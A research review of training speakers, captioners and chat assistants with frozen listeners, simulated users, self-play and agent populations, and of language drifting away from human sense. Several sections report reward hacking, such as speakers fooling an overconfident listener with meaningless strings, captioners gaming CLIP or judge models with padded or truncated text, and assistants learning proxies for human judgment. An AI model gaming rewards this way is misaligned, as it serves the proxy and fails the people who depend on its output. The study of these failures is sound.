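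Limiting the number of candidate captions, C, also limits how much the speaker can improve. If only one in a thousand of the speaker's captions would tell the two pictures apart, a reranker with 20 candidates can select it at most 2% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, since its samples may not suit the task.

Reward training that changes the captioner's parameters has no such limit. When they fine-tuned the captioner for reward without a KL penalty, a captioning model gave the resulting messages an average log-probability of −280, or a probability of about one in 10^121. If the original captioner would have assigned them similar probabilities, C was too large for the bound to rule out any gap.

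A KL penalty discourages large increases in a message's probability but doesn't cap them. The penalty is proportional to the average logarithm of q(m)/p(m), where p(m) is the message's original probability and q(m) is its probability after tuning. Lazaridou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1. If it applies to whole messages, always sending a message whose original probability was p incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/p). Turning a certain loss into a certain win adds 2 points of reward, so the speaker would still gain by doing so with a message the captioner produced once in nearly 500 million samples.

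### When the listener is sure about nonsense

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) observed this kind of exploitation in a referential game where a speaker describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes. They trained listeners on correct descriptions and froze them, then trained speakers solely to raise the listener's probability of picking the target. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) found in the descriptions, while another could use all 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

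With the large vocabulary, the speaker succeeded in 94% of new games with its own listener and 36% with a listener it had not trained with, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of its tokens came from the vocabulary of the original descriptions. With a 15-token vocabulary, the success rates were 90% and 80%. Nobody tested these messages on people, but people would be unlikely to understand the large-vocabulary messages if a second network trained on the same kind of description could not.

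Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. When it received a string unlike anything in its training, it should have spread probability across the three pictures. Instead, it gave most of the probability to one picture, so the speaker could earn its reward with meaningless strings. A small vocabulary rules out most of these strings.

### Captioners tuned against an image retriever

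Image captioning gives a larger test of the same idea. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP as a frozen listener for ordinary photographs. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to score how well a text matches an image. The captioner was a version of GPT-2 first trained to describe images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images whose captions come from the alt-text on the original pages. It was then finetuned with REINFORCE, without human captions. The captioner described a target image, CLIP compared the description with the target and 99 random distractors, and the reward was based on the probability that CLIP gave the target.

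On test images, CLIP picked the target out of 100 candidates 82.5% of the time with the original captions, 94.4% with the tuned ones and 81.6% with human captions.

Dessì and colleagues made the game harder for the human test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose among ten images, with distractors selected for their resemblance to the target. They answered 500 such sets for each type of caption and were correct 36.2% of the time with the original captions, 42.8% with human captions and 47.6% with the tuned captions. The 11.4-point improvement from tuning has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Dessì and colleagues also claim that the tuned captions help people more than human ones do, but this is less secure because the difference is only 4.8 points, with a similar margin.

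The human captions were also a weak standard, because alt-text often makes sense only on its original page. One picture's caption was "digital art selected for the #", while the tuned captioner described it as "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Tuning shifted the adjectives from words like "trendy" and "general" towards colours. People could use the tuned captions even when they were partly wrong. One called a cartoon avatar a bird but also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the person to find the picture.

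People understood the tuned captioner better, even though its score on CIDEr, which measures a caption's similarity to human references, fell from 87.2 to 55.3. Judging by this overlap measure alone, one would conclude only that the captioner had drifted a long way.

CLIP's reward can also damage the language. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) rewarded a captioner for the similarity that CLIP computed between its caption and the image, without using distractors. The share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first rose from 21.8% to 42.5%, compared with 29.5% for human captions, but CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. A caption of aeroplanes at an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Much of the caption still described the picture, but CLIP's training had not made it sensitive to grammar,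 so the captioner could add any words that raised the score.

Cho and colleagues repaired much of this by training CLIP's text encoder to tell human captions from scrambled ones and adding its grammar score to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, but the retrieval score fell to 35.8%, losing about a third of its earlier gain. Annotators preferred these captions overall to those of a purely supervised captioner by 49.0% to 41.8%, which is not quite distinguishable from a tie with 500 judgements. They did not judge captions from the model trained without the grammar score, and nobody had to find an image from a caption, so the study doesn't show how much the damaged wording would have hindered people.

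The two captioning studies used different captioners, training settings and rewards, so it is hard to say why the captions remained normal English in only one of them. A later paper, *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), lists captions that end too early among the typical failures of CLIP-based rewards, and trains a corrected reward model on examples of such failures.

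CLIP and people can also disagree widely before any reward training. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested a CLIP retriever and people on captions from an untuned captioner. Each had to pick the right frame from ten nearly identical frames of a video. On a subset of 1,044 cases, the retriever was right 50.0% of the time and people 12.8%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With human captions, the retriever was right 16.3% of the time and people 54.3%. The researchers built the subset so that the retriever would succeed on exactly half of the captioner's captions, which exaggerates its lead. Across the whole collection, its accuracy with the captioner's captions was 27.9%.

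On that subset, e must be at least 0.37, because the average difference between listener and person can't be smaller than the difference between their average scores. Multiplying e by 20 gives at least 7.4, far above 1, so even a reranker would have no useful guarantee. The captioner and the retriever both used CLIP to process images, and Dessì and colleagues don't know which cues in the captions the retriever used.

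Something similar happens with newer models that researchers prompt without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described invented flags, and 15 people and several models tried to identify the flags from its descriptions. People did about as well as the average model, but another copy of GPT did better than people in every condition.

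### Frozen partners for larger models

Recent captioning systems often replace the listener with a frozen judge that rates the caption directly. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, tried two such judges on a captioner with three billion parameters. One gave higher ratings to short captions, and the captioner's output shrank to just ":description". The other gave higher ratings to long captions, and the captioner padded its text with passages unrelated to the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a less obvious failure, in which captioners trained on a single overall rating made fewer false statements partly by leaving facts out.

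Xing and colleagues had better results with a reward closer to a referential game. A frozen language model that couldn't see the image answered multiple-choice questions about it from the caption alone, and the captioner's reward was the share of correct answers. On benchmarks that work the same way, average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, compared with 38.4% and 42.5% for the two judges. But the model answering the benchmark questions was a fine-tuned version of the one used for the reward, and the comparison involved no human readers.

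Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, did test people. Their speaker was Molmo, a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, trained with REINFORCE and a KL penalty to describe one object in a photograph. In the simplest version, a frozen copy of Molmo read the description and pointed at a spot, and the speaker earned a reward if the spot was on the object. People then listened to the descriptions and clicked where they thought the object was. The test covered 800 examples with three people for each, and a majority had to click on the object for a description to count as successful.

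Other versions of the reward gave credit word by word. A "closer" reward credited each word for moving the listener's guess towards the object. A "first hit" reward credited only the words up to the first correct guess, plus the decision to stop. Wright and Suhr used these rewards both with ordinary Molmo and with a version they had trained on 16,982 recordings of where people looked while hearing a description.

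| Speaker | Success with people | Words per description | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Molmo | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Success reward, ordinary listener | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Closer reward, ordinary listener | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| First-hit reward, ordinary listener | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Closer reward, gaze listener | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| First-hit reward, gaze listener | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
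| Human-written | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The success reward improved the human score by 10.8 points, with a margin of about 4. Together with the 2023 captioning result, this is good evidence that training with a frozen listener can make a speaker's messages more useful to people. However, the speaker improved by saying more, and its descriptions were still less successful than the human-written ones despite being over five times as long.

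The gap between machine and human listeners reappeared when speakers were asked to be brief. Wright and Suhr measured how far each speaker fell short of human-written descriptions in success and length combined, using both people and a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL, as listeners. The untuned speaker's distance was 1.41 with either listener. The speaker tuned using the first-hit reward and the ordinary listener had a distance of 0.99 with Qwen but 1.49 with people. A developer who tested only with Qwen would have seen a clear improvement, even though the share of people who found the object had fallen by more than eight percentage points.

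Training with the gaze listener avoided most of that loss. With the first-hit reward, people succeeded 73.3% of the time on descriptions tuned to the gaze listener and 66.8% on those tuned to the ordinary listener, although the gaze-listener descriptions were also about two words longer. With the closer reward, the two sets of descriptions were similar in length, and human success differed by only 1.6 points, well within sampling error.

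## How faithful must the simulated human be?

The results with Wright and Suhr's gaze listener suggest that a frozen partner protects intelligibility only to the extent that it behaves like a person. The cleanest test of this idea, which involves no language, comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019). In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they trained agents to cook with a partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, then paired them with people.

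In the game, two cooks share a small kitchen. They earn 20 points by cooking three onions into a soup and serving it in a dish. They can't send messages, so each has to anticipate what the other will do. A wrong guess does more harm here than in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistake only helps. In one example from the paper, an agent makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points if its human partner chose well, but the person chooses badly and they get 1.

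For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and split them at random into two halves. They trained one imitation model on the first half, as a training partner, and another on the second half, to stand in for people in tests. They then trained three kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself, and the second learned in a population of three. The third started in self-play and finished its training with the first imitation model, which was kept frozen. In most kitchens, agents that practised with the imitation model from the start never learned to cook well and relied on it to earn the reward.

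The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. They struggled to match even a simple imitation of a person when paired with the simulated human. The agent trained with the imitation model did much better.

In the test with people, 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with a single agent. The imitation-trained agent outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better one in the remaining two. Over all kitchens, its lead was significant against both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). However, the lead was smaller than in simulation and depended partly on which games were counted. Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, many of them because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When those uncooperative games were included, the lead over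 self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

They suggest that the lead shrank because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even with a person in the way, and people learned to move. The stand-in didn't learn during a game, so it kept colliding with such agents. The imitation model used in training had the same limitation, so the agent trained with it couldn't learn to take advantage of human adaptation.

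The quality of the imitation seems to have mattered too. In two kitchens the model imitated people very poorly, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the agent trained with it did less well there. Their planning experiment shows that even a small mismatch can seriously hurt performance. A planner played well with the stand-in when it computed its moves from an exact copy of that model. When it used the other imitation model instead, which differed only in the half of the recordings it had learned from, the planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Both models were deterministic in this experiment, which makes loops more likely, and the agents that learned by trial and error coped better with the same mismatch.

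The benefit might instead come from variety, because an imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent and so gives its partner practice in a wider range of situations. That practice might help even if the model were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents also failed, but their population had only three members, all with the same network design. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, grant that training with an imitation model can improve generalization, but they pursue variety without human recordings, an approach that belongs with partner populations.

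### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Developers now train chat assistants in much the same way. A frozen language model, called the user simulator, receives a goal, such as writing a blog post about learning a language, and writes the user's messages. The assistant sees only those messages. After a few turns, a separate model or an automatic test scores the conversation, and reinforcement learning uses the score to update the assistant.

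The simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model with a prompt telling it to play a user. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used GPT-4o-mini in this way to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their reward credits each reply with the expected value of the whole conversation that follows from it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\big]$$

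Here m_j is the assistant's reply at turn j, t_{1:j} is the conversation up to and including that reply, f is a continuation and g is the user's goal. R* adds task success, a penalty for the text the user has to read and write, and another language model's rating of the interaction. The simulator supplies the user's side of f. If the simulator answers a clarifying question that a person would ignore, the assistant gets credit for a question that would have wasted a person's time.

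In simulated conversations about documents, code and mathematics, training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best untrained baseline. A model also rated the assistant 46.3% more interactive, although the reward had directly favoured interactivity. Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with an anonymous assistant. With the trained assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. Training with a prompted simulator can evidently help people, but the percentages don't show how much of the gain was lost with real users, because the human and simulated tests measured different things.

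Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a better simulator helps assistants more, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of one assistant, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and varied only the simulator. The four simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to play a user: one with a basic prompt, one that began with a real person's opening message, and one with a persona such as "Be Impatient". They fine-tuned the fourth on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

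Two language models that knew the user's goal scored the assistant from 0 to 10 in each conversation of up to five rounds, and the table rescales these scores to 100. The unseen simulator learned from WildChat conversations of a different period, and no assistant trained with it. For the checklist column, models judged the assistant's next reply in 1,024 real conversations against a list of requirements. Gains are in points over the untrained assistant.

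| Simulator used in training | Gain with that simulator | Gain with the unseen simulator | Gain on checklists | People preferring it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 20.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 23.5 | 13.6 | 5.5 | Not tested |
| Personas | 20.7 | 15.7 | 6.6 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 21.6 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 58.1% |

Every assistant gained 20 to 24 points with its own simulator, so the partner score could not be used to identify the best simulator. The differences between simulators are clear in the other columns. With the basic prompt, the assistant gained 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with the unseen simulator, but had no detectable gain with people.

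The last column comes from 283 people who each did a writing task over at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one. The 95% interval for the basic-prompt assistant runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, and for the fine-tuned simulator's assistant from 54.3% to 61.8%. In a direct comparison, people chose the fine-tuned simulator's assistant 57.3% of the time. Some said the basic-prompt assistant was stiff and used too many bullet points.

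These results favour fine-tuning, but several features of the study probably exaggerate its advantage. The fine-tuned simulator, the unseen simulator and the checklists all draw on WildChat. The human test used only writing tasks, and the fine-tuned simulator's largest advantage on the checklists was in creative writing, where it scored 12.9 points above the basic prompt. The difference was not significant for mathematics and coding. Most importantly, people compared the fine-tuned simulator only with the crudest prompt. Personas closed about half of that gap on the checklists, so a well-prompted simulator might have helped people too.

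That would also be easier to reconcile with CollabLLM, which prompted its simulator to copy the style of the user's earlier messages and show typical user behaviour. Wu and colleagues also used a different reward, which favoured short, interactive conversations. An assistant trained with quite an unrealistic user can still learn to ask what tone a document should have, and people may appreciate the question. How faithful the simulator must be therefore seems to depend on what the assistant is learning from it.

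### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The people and the simulators received the same written roles and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

People wrote short messages far more often than a prompted GPT-4o did (29.0% of messages compared with 1.0%) and polite ones less often (15.3% compared with 49.0%). A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator often gave a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, usually politely, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs.

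This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. These figures come from testing rather than training, but an assistant that trains with such users will get little practice at drawing out missing details or calming an annoyed customer. This is the same kind of problem as pragmatic drift, because the assistant's English may be perfect while its habits suit a partner who reads everything and volunteers whatever is needed.

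Zhou and colleagues summarize the resemblance in an index from 0 to 100. It averages four aspects of behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings users gave afterwards. For each behaviour, the score compares a simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o, for example, scored 48 points for politeness and 7 for its share of short messages. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The behavioural part is approximate because it relies on counting words and phrases, and the human participants were paid to play customers.

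Fine-tuning on people's messages does not reliably correct these differences. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b this way on 343,951 WildChat conversations. In open-ended chat it resembled people far more closely than a prompted GPT-4o did. But Zhou and colleagues included UserLM-8b among their 31 simulators, and it did worse than GPT-4o in customer service.

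| Measure | People | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: variety of wording in opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Chat: overlap with the wording of the assigned goal | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Chat: a detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
| Customer service: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Customer service: overall resemblance to people | 92.7 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

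UserLM-8b put nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes in each customer-service message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The other three specialized simulators in the study also scored below most of the large general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates these simulators produced to their limited ability to follow complex role-play instructions. A simulator that learned from people chatting with ChatGPT may therefore imitate those people well but an airline's customers poorly. Zhou and colleagues did not test a simulator fine-tuned on customer-service conversations with an agent.

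A simulator that makes the assistant fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on programming and mathematics problems. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They present the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but they did not test the assistant with live users. UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the original task, such as a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions, far more often than the GPT-4o user did (43.8% against 1.1%). These added demands probably account for some of the drop.

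The scoring can also misrepresent human judgment. In customer service, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people would find the agent by 55% of the rating scale. The benchmark's automatic score, which is based on the final state of a database, often differed from people's judgments. People considered 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. An assistant trained on either signal would learn to satisfy a proxy for human judgment, however faithful its simulated user was.

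### Does a stronger model make a better imitation?

A more capable model does not reliably make a better simulator with prompting alone. Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model behind their persona simulator with newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their assistants then satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% before, and neither change was significant. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models resembled people more closely, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other model families.

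Naous and colleagues conclude more strongly that better assistants make worse simulators, but their own measurements are more mixed. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures, including variety of wording, and lost on the other three. It was much more likely to forget its role and start answering its own questions. A Llama chat model with eight billion parameters also beat a one-billion version on three of the six, two of them by tiny margins.

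Fine-tuned simulators do improve with size. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistants satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items, respectively. The researchers did not test the assistants trained with the larger simulators with people. UserLM-8b also scored better than its one-billion-parameter counterpart on all six of Naous and colleagues' measures.

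The type of model a simulator is trained from may explain the difference. A chat model has already learned to be cooperative, thorough and well organized, and a more capable one may be better at this. Naous and colleagues got their best simulators by starting from base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants. The larger simulator predicted people's messages better than the smaller one when both started from base models, but worse when both started from chat models, with a perplexity of 27.25 compared with 18.45 for the smaller.

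More elaborate prompting also has unpredictable effects. Suh and colleagues' personas produced a better assistant. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found, GPT-5-mini's resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks, because correcting some habits made others worse.

### Self-play that carried over to people

An agent may not need an imitation of a person to practise with, although everything above assumes that it does. The best evidence is *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, in which two copies of GPT-3.5 played the bargaining game of Lewis and colleagues 500 times. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average rewards, then repeated the procedure for up to ten rounds. The main experiments used neither human dialogues nor a frozen imitation of a person.

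Each player's reward was its own points plus λ times the other player's. Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, while λ = 1 makes the players fully cooperative, with a shared score of up to 19. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers then played against the models, producing 1,175 dialogues.

| Game | Score with itself, before and after | Score with people, before and after | Deals with itself, after | Deals with people, after |
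|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |

These are large gains with people, but the model started from a very low level. Before training, it broke the game's rules, invented objects and contradicted itself, and in the original game it reached a deal with people only 13.3% of the time. After training, rule errors occurred in less than 1% of games, and the share of inconsistent messages in the original game fell from 27% to 6%. Almost all the improvement with people came from completing more deals, and among games that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds. In the original game, the final results with people were close to those of Lewis and colleagues' supervised agent, though the rules and payments differed.

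This helps explain why the language stayed usable. Following the rules and offering only objects that exist are useful with any partner, so the model could gain a lot of reward without developing a private code. Lewis and colleagues' network had already learned the game from human dialogues, so it had less to gain from learning these basics.

Pretraining probably helped too. The researchers suggest that because GPT-3.5 learned from text by an enormous number of people, playing against itself may resemble playing with a population. They also suggest that a better language model may be less vulnerable to the harmful effects of self-play.

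The training method also offers some protection. Filtered fine-tuning is a supervised update on dialogues the model has just produced, with both players fixed while it produces them. If the model learned to reproduce the kept dialogues exactly, keeping the better half would at most double any dialogue's probability in that round. The first round allowed an increase of about fifteenfold or more, because at most 6.8% of dialogues could pass the filter. Even ten doublings multiply a probability by about a thousand, so the limit is weak, but it is far tighter than under reward training that can make almost any string probable.

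Pretraining and filtering were not enough when the researchers set λ = −1, which makes the game strictly competitive. The players started from the same model and used a similar filter, and they got better at reaching agreements with themselves. But in preliminary tests, even the best of them routinely failed to reach one with people. A player gains nothing by being helpful in such a game, so the incentives may explain the difference.

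In the cooperative game, the model also showed signs of adapting to the wrong partner. Its dialogues became much longer during training, which does no harm when the reader is another copy of the model. But people sometimes didn't read the long messages in full, and the deal fell through. In 89.6% of its games with itself, but only 38.0% of its games with people, the model reached a division that couldn't be improved for one player without making the other worse off.

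The researchers also suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. In a separate run of the original game, they first fine-tuned the model on games played by GPT-4. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6, while its score with itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the drop could be partly noise. In the main cooperative run, the score with people also peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

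## Does pairing agents at random within a group keep their language human?

In the bargaining self-play, both players were copies of one model. In a population, each agent has several separate partners, all of which keep learning, so using a code that only one partner understands should reduce the agent's reward.

In the ten-word game with one speaker and four listeners, each round pairs the speaker with a random listener. Three listeners keep the human code, and the fourth has moved to a private code in which every word has a different meaning. The speaker averages 0.75 with the human code and 0.25 with the private one. If the fourth listener were its only partner, the speaker would score 0 with the human code and 1.0 with the private one.

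The same holds for smaller changes. If the fourth listener has swapped only two of the ten words, the speaker earns 0.95 by keeping the human code and 0.85 by copying the swap. If that were its only listener, the speaker would earn 0.8 by keeping the human code and 1.0 by copying the swap.

Random pairing discourages a single agent from switching to a private code, but it doesn't stop a group from switching together. If all four listeners move to the private code, the speaker earns 1.0 by using it and nothing by using the human code. When k of n listeners have moved, the speaker earns k/n on average with the private code and 1 − k/n with the human code, so it does better to switch once more than half have moved.

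It is quite plausible that the whole group drifts together. If the listeners start as copies of one pretrained network, they misread the same human words and respond to the same odd alternatives. A new usage that succeeds with one listener will probably succeed with the others, and all four listeners then learn from the same speaker. Preventing this requires something outside the group, such as supervised updates on human data.

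### One questioner with three answerers

*Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) tested random pairing in the picture-guessing dialogue of Das and colleagues, the source of the answerer that people played with in GuessWhich. They report that when the same two agents train together for too long, they start to write ungrammatical and meaningless sentences, even as the questioner's estimate of the picture improves. In one exchange, the questioner asks "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replies "you couldn't be late teens, his".

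Agarwal and colleagues first trained all the agents with 15 supervised passes over about 82,000 human dialogues. They then set up one group with one questioner and three answerers, and another with three questioners and one answerer. The three agents in the same role started with identical parameters. For each batch of pictures, the researchers picked one of the three at random. That agent held a ten-round dialogue about each picture with the single agent in the other role, and the researchers updated both using REINFORCE.

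Training moved from human data to reward. For each picture, the agents learned the first K rounds from human dialogue and the remaining 10 − K from reward. K started at 9 and fell steadily to 0 over ten passes through the data. If K fell by one per pass, the agents learned 45% of all rounds in this phase from human dialogue. An ordinary pair, with one questioner and one answerer, followed the same curriculum.

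To compare the language, 61 people ranked four systems from 1 (best) to 4 on their dialogues about 102 randomly chosen pictures. Those who judged the answers saw the picture, and those who judged the questions saw only its caption. The last row of the table comes from an automatic test in which the answerer ranked 100 candidate answers to a human question. The score is the average rank of the human answer. Lower numbers are better in every row.

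| Average rank | Supervised only | Ordinary pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question relevance | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Question grammar | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Coherence, judged with the caption | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Answer relevance | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Answer grammar | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
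| Coherence, judged with the picture | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Human answer among 100 candidates | 5.32 | 7.10 | 5.50 | 5.56 |

The ordinary pair ranked far below the other systems on every human measure (p < 0.0001). The group with three questioners beat the group with three answerers on answer relevance and overall coherence. The other differences among the two groups and the supervised agents were not significant.

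Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training in a group can eliminate the loss of intelligibility that reward training causes. That conclusion is too strong, because each row is based on only about 50 rankings, which could easily miss a moderate difference. Rankings also give only an order, so they don't show how readable any of the dialogues were. But the ordinary pair's language was clearly worse than either group's.

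An earlier and much smaller test gave less consistent results. In *Mind Your Language* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018), 20 students ranked dialogues about four pictures. For overall coherence, where lower ranks are better, the ordinary pair averaged 3.05 and the two groups 2.30 and 1.85, but the supervised agents did nearly as badly as the pair, at 2.80.

The automatic scores also need caution. *Mind Your Language* reports that the supervised answerer ranked the human answer first 34.7% of the time, in the top five 57.7% and in the top ten 72.7%. Its mean reciprocal rank therefore could not exceed 0.51, but the paper reports 0.610. The other three systems' scores have the same inconsistency, so at least one of the measures must be wrong or have an unusual definition. Still, the share of human answers ranked first follows the same pattern as the human rankings. It fell from 34.7%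 to 16.0% in the ordinary pair and stayed at 34.8% and 33.6% in the groups.

### What did the groups give up in the task?

To measure task performance, Agarwal and colleagues ranked the 40,000 test pictures by distance from the questioner's estimate and recorded the percentile of the true picture. The supervised agents' score fell with each round of dialogue, while the scores of all three reward-trained systems stayed stable. The researchers present this as evidence that groups protect the language without lowering task performance.

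All these scores fall between 86.5% and about 88%. A score of 87% means that about 5,200 of the 40,000 pictures ranked above the true one. More importantly, the reward-trained agents did not improve as the dialogue went on, although every round gave the questioner more information. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the agents' recurrent networks forget earlier rounds.

The questioner may also have relied mostly on the caption, as Mironenco and colleagues found with their supervised pair. If the conversation adds so little, agents can go back to readable English and perform almost as well. We therefore can't infer much from this result about tasks in which a private code would bring a large advantage.

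### Was it the number of partners?

The 61 judges only observed, and no human played the game with the agents, so the study has no score from human play that could reveal pragmatic drift. For example, if the agents had started using "yes" in answer to one question to signal that the picture was taken outdoors, an observer would not notice.

A separate problem is that agents sharing a role were trained less. Agarwal and colleagues gave every reward-trained system the same total training, but each batch used only one of the three agents that shared a role. Each of those agents therefore received about a third of the reward updates, roughly what it would get from three and a third passes instead of ten, and so had less opportunity to drift. The published comparisons do not control for this, for example by training a group for three times as long, or by training an ordinary pair in which one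 agent updates on only a third of the batches.

Fewer updates can't directly explain all the benefit, because the single agent in each group received the full number. The single questioner's questions still ranked 2.20 for relevance, compared with 3.57 in the ordinary pair, and the single answerer's answers ranked 1.84, compared with 3.77. However, both agents had partners that learned at about a third of the usual speed. A slow partner takes longer to adopt a new code, which makes it a little like a frozen one. The groups' better language may therefore come from slow partners, multiple partners, or both.

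In the conference version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) add a mathematical argument that extra partners act as a regularizer, a term that keeps a model from fitting its training too closely. With N answerers, the questioner's total prediction error is

$$\big(y_t^{(1)}-y^{gt}\big)^2+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\big(y_t^{(i)}-y^{gt}\big)^2$$

Here y^gt is the list of numbers describing the true picture, and y_t^(i) is the questioner's estimate of it after t rounds with answerer i. The first term is the error of an ordinary pair, and Agarwal and colleagues treat the rest as the regularizer.

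The extra terms penalize a code that only answerer 1 understands. But they don't refer to English, and they all fall to zero if every answerer learns the same perfect private code, so the formula leads to the same conclusion as the example with four listeners. In this experiment, the supervised rounds and the English starting point connected the group to human language, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test a group without them.

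### Groups that start with no language

Experiments without human language show the effect of random pairing by itself. In *Shaping representation through communication* (Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019), the speakers are encoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers, and the listeners are decoders that rebuild the picture from the list. Each training step pairs a random encoder with a random decoder. Because the encoder has no information about which decoder it is paired with, the researchers hoped it would have to produce a code any decoder could use.

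The networks partly avoided this by making their codes recognizable. Tieleman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which encoder had produced a code. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it was right every time, even with 16 encoders. On handwritten digits, it was right 84% of the time with two encoders, where guessing would give 50%, and 9% with 16, where guessing would give 6%. A decoder could therefore often identify the encoder from the code and interpret the code accordingly. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for recognizable codes.

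Larger groups rebuilt the pictures less accurately, but their codes carried more information about what the pictures showed. On the digits, a simple classifier identified the category from the codes more easily as the group grew, while on CIFAR-100 the benefit levelled off at two to four members. The codes also became more similar to human judgments, in that concepts people describe with the same attributes, such as having whiskers, tended to get similar codes. The gains were small, but a set of encoders trained in separate pairs did not match them.

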